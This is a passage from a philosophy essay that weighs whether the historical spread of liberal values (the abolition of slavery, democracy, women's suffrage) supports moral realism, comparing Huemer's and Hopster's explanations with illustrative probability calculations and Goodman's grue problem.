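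His evidence covers many issues. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery, which Aristotle and the Bible accepted, is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Governments have abandoned judicial torture and given women the vote. In 1804 the sitting vice president of the United States shot Alexander Hamilton in a duel over insulting remarks. Fighting a duel would now end a political career.

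Huemer argues that evolution can't explain the shift toward liberal values. The changes happened much too fast, and there is no reason to think that racists began to have fewer children in the 1960s. Liberal values also tend to oppose the biases that natural selection would have favoured, such as preferring one's own group. Culture doesn't explain much either, because the question is why so many cultures changed in the same direction. One could explain the end of slavery by industrialization, and votes for women and the end of torture by two other causes, but then it would be a coincidence that all three fit a single moral outlook.

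Huemer's own explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have slowly come to see this. In his account, a few people at any time are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. They tend to be thoughtful and influential, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke, for example, defended toleration for people of other religions in 1689 but refused it to atheists. Once others had accepted Locke's view, it was easier to see that atheists deserved toleration too.

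This also gives Huemer an answer to Harman that doesn't require injustice to cause anything:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So it was probable that people would come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So it was probable that people would abolish slavery.

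If explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, then the injustice of slavery helps explain its abolition. The argument depends mostly on its first step, which rests on Huemer's view that we can know some things without relying on the senses, as in mathematics, and that this capacity extends to ethics.

The second step matters as well, because realism doesn't tell us which values people will converge on. A realist in Aristotle's Athens who thought slavery natural would have expected the rest of the world to come round to it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a liberal trend has probability 0.8 if there are moral truths we can discover and they are liberal, and 0.1 if there are such truths and they are not liberal. Someone who hasn't yet considered the trend, and is 40% sure that the truths are liberal if there are any, should give the trend a probability of

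0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38

on realism, and not 0.8. Huemer thinks liberalism deserves a high place among the candidates because its parts fit together so well. But most of us find liberal values plausible partly because we live at the end of the trend, so it is hard to say what we would have thought beforehand.

### Hopster's other causes

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that values have broadly shifted towards liberalism, but thinks the shift was less regular than Huemer suggests. He argues that antirealists, who deny that there are moral truths independent of us, can explain the shift better.

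His best point is that the changes were not independent. Campaigners against slavery were often campaigning against racism too, and campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Countries also copied and pressured one another. The American Revolution set an example for the French, and governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 after negotiating its text at the United Nations. Weak evidence adds up only if the observations are independent. If fifty countries abolished slavery largely because a few had done so and pressed the rest, the fifty abolitions are closer to a few observations than to fifty.

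Hopster acknowledges that copying doesn't explain why liberal values were the ones that spread. He attributes this to causes that many countries shared, such as industry, trade, education and the memory of the Second World War. People in a global economy regularly deal with strangers of other races and religions, and norms of equal treatment make this easier. He also points to the demand for consistency in arguments. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms may feel pressure, when a friend points this out, to find a relevant difference or change one of the two opinions. Such demands can widen the circle of people whose interests count, and they require only that people dislike contradicting themselves.

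The demand for consistency helps Hopster less than the economic causes do. A slave owner could restore consistency by deciding that poor white labourers don't deserve respect either. Hopster grants that such reasoning can also make people less inclusive, so something else has to explain the trend toward inclusion.

Slavery is Hopster's main test case. If recognizing that slavery is wrong had triggered abolition, we would expect abolition to have come soon after people made the case against slavery. But people had argued against it long before the campaigns succeeded. Hopster relies on Nigel Pleasants, who argued in 2010 that abolitionists succeeded only once a market economy with wage labour offered a practical alternative. Huemer can fit this into his account, since people find it easier to admit that a practice is wrong when they no longer depend on it. But then wage labour explains the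 timing, and it is less clear what the wrongness of slavery adds to the explanation.

*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, proposes wealth as the main cause of the trend toward liberal values, arguing that the usual effects of rising wealth on values fit the data much better than the idea that the world is slowly learning moral truth. Huemer objected to explanations of this kind because rich aristocrats in the past were not liberal. The post doubts this objection because wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals. For example, rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. The post also denies that the trend is convergence in the strict sense, since values may have changed a great deal without varying less from person to person than they did thousands of years ago.

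Some of Hopster's other arguments are weaker. He counts it as a virtue of antirealism that it can accommodate convergence, divergence and moral regress alike. But a hypothesis that fits every outcome can't give each a high probability, so it gains little support when any one occurs. He does make one real prediction, that moral opinion will shift when previously excluded people join the discussion, as happened with race and sex. Realists can expect this too, since excluded people know things about their own treatment that others don't.

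Huemer's argument mainly lacks a case in which realists and their opponents disagree about what will happen. If wealth, peace and education make people liberal, a realist can say that these are the favourable circumstances in which people see moral truths. A naturalist realist could go further, since Railton's account of how neglected interests lead to unrest gives a reason to expect that societies will come to take more people's interests into account. *Moral Teleology* attributes the changes that we now welcome to cultural evolution and claims that no form of realism can explain moral progress.

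### How much convergence is worth

Some illustrative figures show what depends on this dispute. Let realism here include the assumption that people can discover moral truths, and suppose that someone starts with even odds between it and its rivals. Suppose too that the convergence we have seen has probability 0.6 if realism is true. If Hopster is roughly right, and trade, wealth and imitation would have produced it about as often anyway, we might give it probability 0.5 on the rival views. The probability of realism then becomes

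0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

If Huemer is right that it would be a striking coincidence on the rival views, we might say 0.2 instead:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

So whether there is almost no evidence or fairly good evidence depends on how often societies like ours would have become liberal without any moral truths to discover. Nobody can count how often that happens, because history contains only one world economy and one period of industrialization.

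A realist who accepts the second calculation must also accept that a failure to converge would have counted against realism. If convergence has probability 0.6 on realism and 0.2 on its rivals, a failure to converge has probabilities 0.4 and 0.8, and would have lowered the probability of realism from 50% to about 33%. Hopster notes that over the previous decade some countries had become less committed to liberal values. If the retreat spread and lasted for a century, someone persuaded by Huemer ought to become less confident in realism. A realist who would explain any such retreat, however long, as the return of old biases can't also treat the advance of liberal values as evidence for realism.

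### When realism gives no figure

All these figures depend on the assumption that people can discover moral truths. Schechter follows Enoch in calling the strongest form of non-naturalism "robust moral realism". On this view, moral facts have no effect on what anyone thinks.

If eating meat is wrong in this sense, its wrongness won't cause anyone to believe that it is wrong. The view also makes no predictions about advertising, the price of meat or what schools will teach. Someone who knows only that there is a moral truth about eating meat therefore has no basis for putting the probability that most people will believe it is wrong in 2100 at 0.6 rather than 0.2 or 0.9. This differs from having a likelihood ratio of 1, which would require a definite probability equal to the rival view's. Robust realists usually add that our moral beliefs are mostly true, which does constrain what we should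 expect people to believe. But Street and Schechter ask them to explain this added claim, and until they do, its predictions rest on a stipulation.

Huemer relies on a comparison with mathematics, where experts agree about most theorems although numbers cause nothing. But mathematicians have proofs that people from any culture can check line by line, and moral philosophers have nothing that produces agreement as reliably. Even in mathematics, some truths may be unknowable. *Ethics: How Hard Can It Be?* (2025), a chapter in a collection on normative realism, gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Mathematicians have shown that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. We can accept that we may never know whether it is true, but many people find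 it strange that we might never be able to know how we ought to live.

The chapter asks whether a realist is entitled to find this strange. We would expect humans to be able to discover moral truths that depend on human attitudes. If moral truths don't depend on our attitudes, realists need a reason to think that they are easier to know than truths about infinite collections, and that reason mustn't make them depend on us. Realists who have no such reason should allow that the true morality might be as inaccessible as the answer to the continuum hypothesis. They then shouldn't predict that people will converge on it, and lasting disagreement would be no evidence against their view.

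In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, Enoch argues that disagreement about what is right or good doesn't undermine the robust view. The defence may succeed, but if widespread disagreement were no evidence at all against realism, then widespread agreement would be no evidence for it.

### Emeralds and the demand for predictions

A critic may say that a belief that leads us to expect nothing isn't worth having. In 2007 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put this as the demand that beliefs should "pay rent" in anticipated experiences. This is more modest than Ayer's principle, because it implies only that we should drop a belief that predicts nothing, not that the belief is meaningless. Robust realists and error theorists expect to see the same things in the playground and the courtroom, so by this standard we should drop the robust realist's extra belief.

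A realist can answer that standards of evidence fail the same test. The standard example comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. An emerald is grue if it is green and first seen before 2030, or blue and first seen later. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue have therefore both made every observation to date certain, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

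The two hypotheses make different predictions, since only the second implies that miners will dig up blue emeralds in 2030. The belief that emeralds are green therefore meets the demand. But we also believe that *it is more reasonable now* to expect green emeralds than grue ones, and this belief is hard to test. If miners did find blue emeralds in 2030, we would admit that people who expected grue emeralds had guessed correctly. Most of us would still think their guess had been unreasonable when they made it, just as it is foolish to bet a house on a lottery ticket even if the ticket wins.

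The past success of expecting things to stay the same doesn't justify preferring that rule to all others. People who expected emeralds to turn blue in 1990 were wrong, but the rule "expect green until 2030 and blue afterwards" has been right as often as ours. We prefer ours because we gave it much better odds at the start, and no observation gave us a reason to do so.

In a 2025 online debate about objective morality, a critic of realism replied that predicting the color of emeralds differs from answering moral questions because forming beliefs has a goal built into it. The critic argued that when we ask whether to expect green or grue emeralds, we are asking what to expect if we want to be right about the world, whereas moral questions make sense only once someone has specified a goal or standard. The realist answered that wanting to be right doesn't settle the matter, because people who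 expect grue emeralds also want to be right and think their rule is the way to do it. The critic then accepted that "reasonable" is also relative to a goal, but said that this goal is so widely shared that we don't notice it.

I think the realist was right on the narrow point. Anyone who requires every belief to predict some experience must either give up the belief that green is the more reasonable expectation or treat it as a report of a shared habit. Few people who make this demand would accept either option. This point also affects the calculations above, because each began with odds that did not come from experience.

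But the comparison defends moral realism without being evidence for it. Like Koons's argument about justified belief, it shows that morality isn't alone in failing the test, and a critic can accept the same conclusion about both. Belief in moral truths is also easier to give up than rules for learning from the past. An error theorist who looks at a thermometer and puts on a coat is already relying on some such rule, and so is anyone who tries to argue her out of it. She can put on the coat, and decide whether to lend it to someone who is shivering, without believing that there are moral truths.
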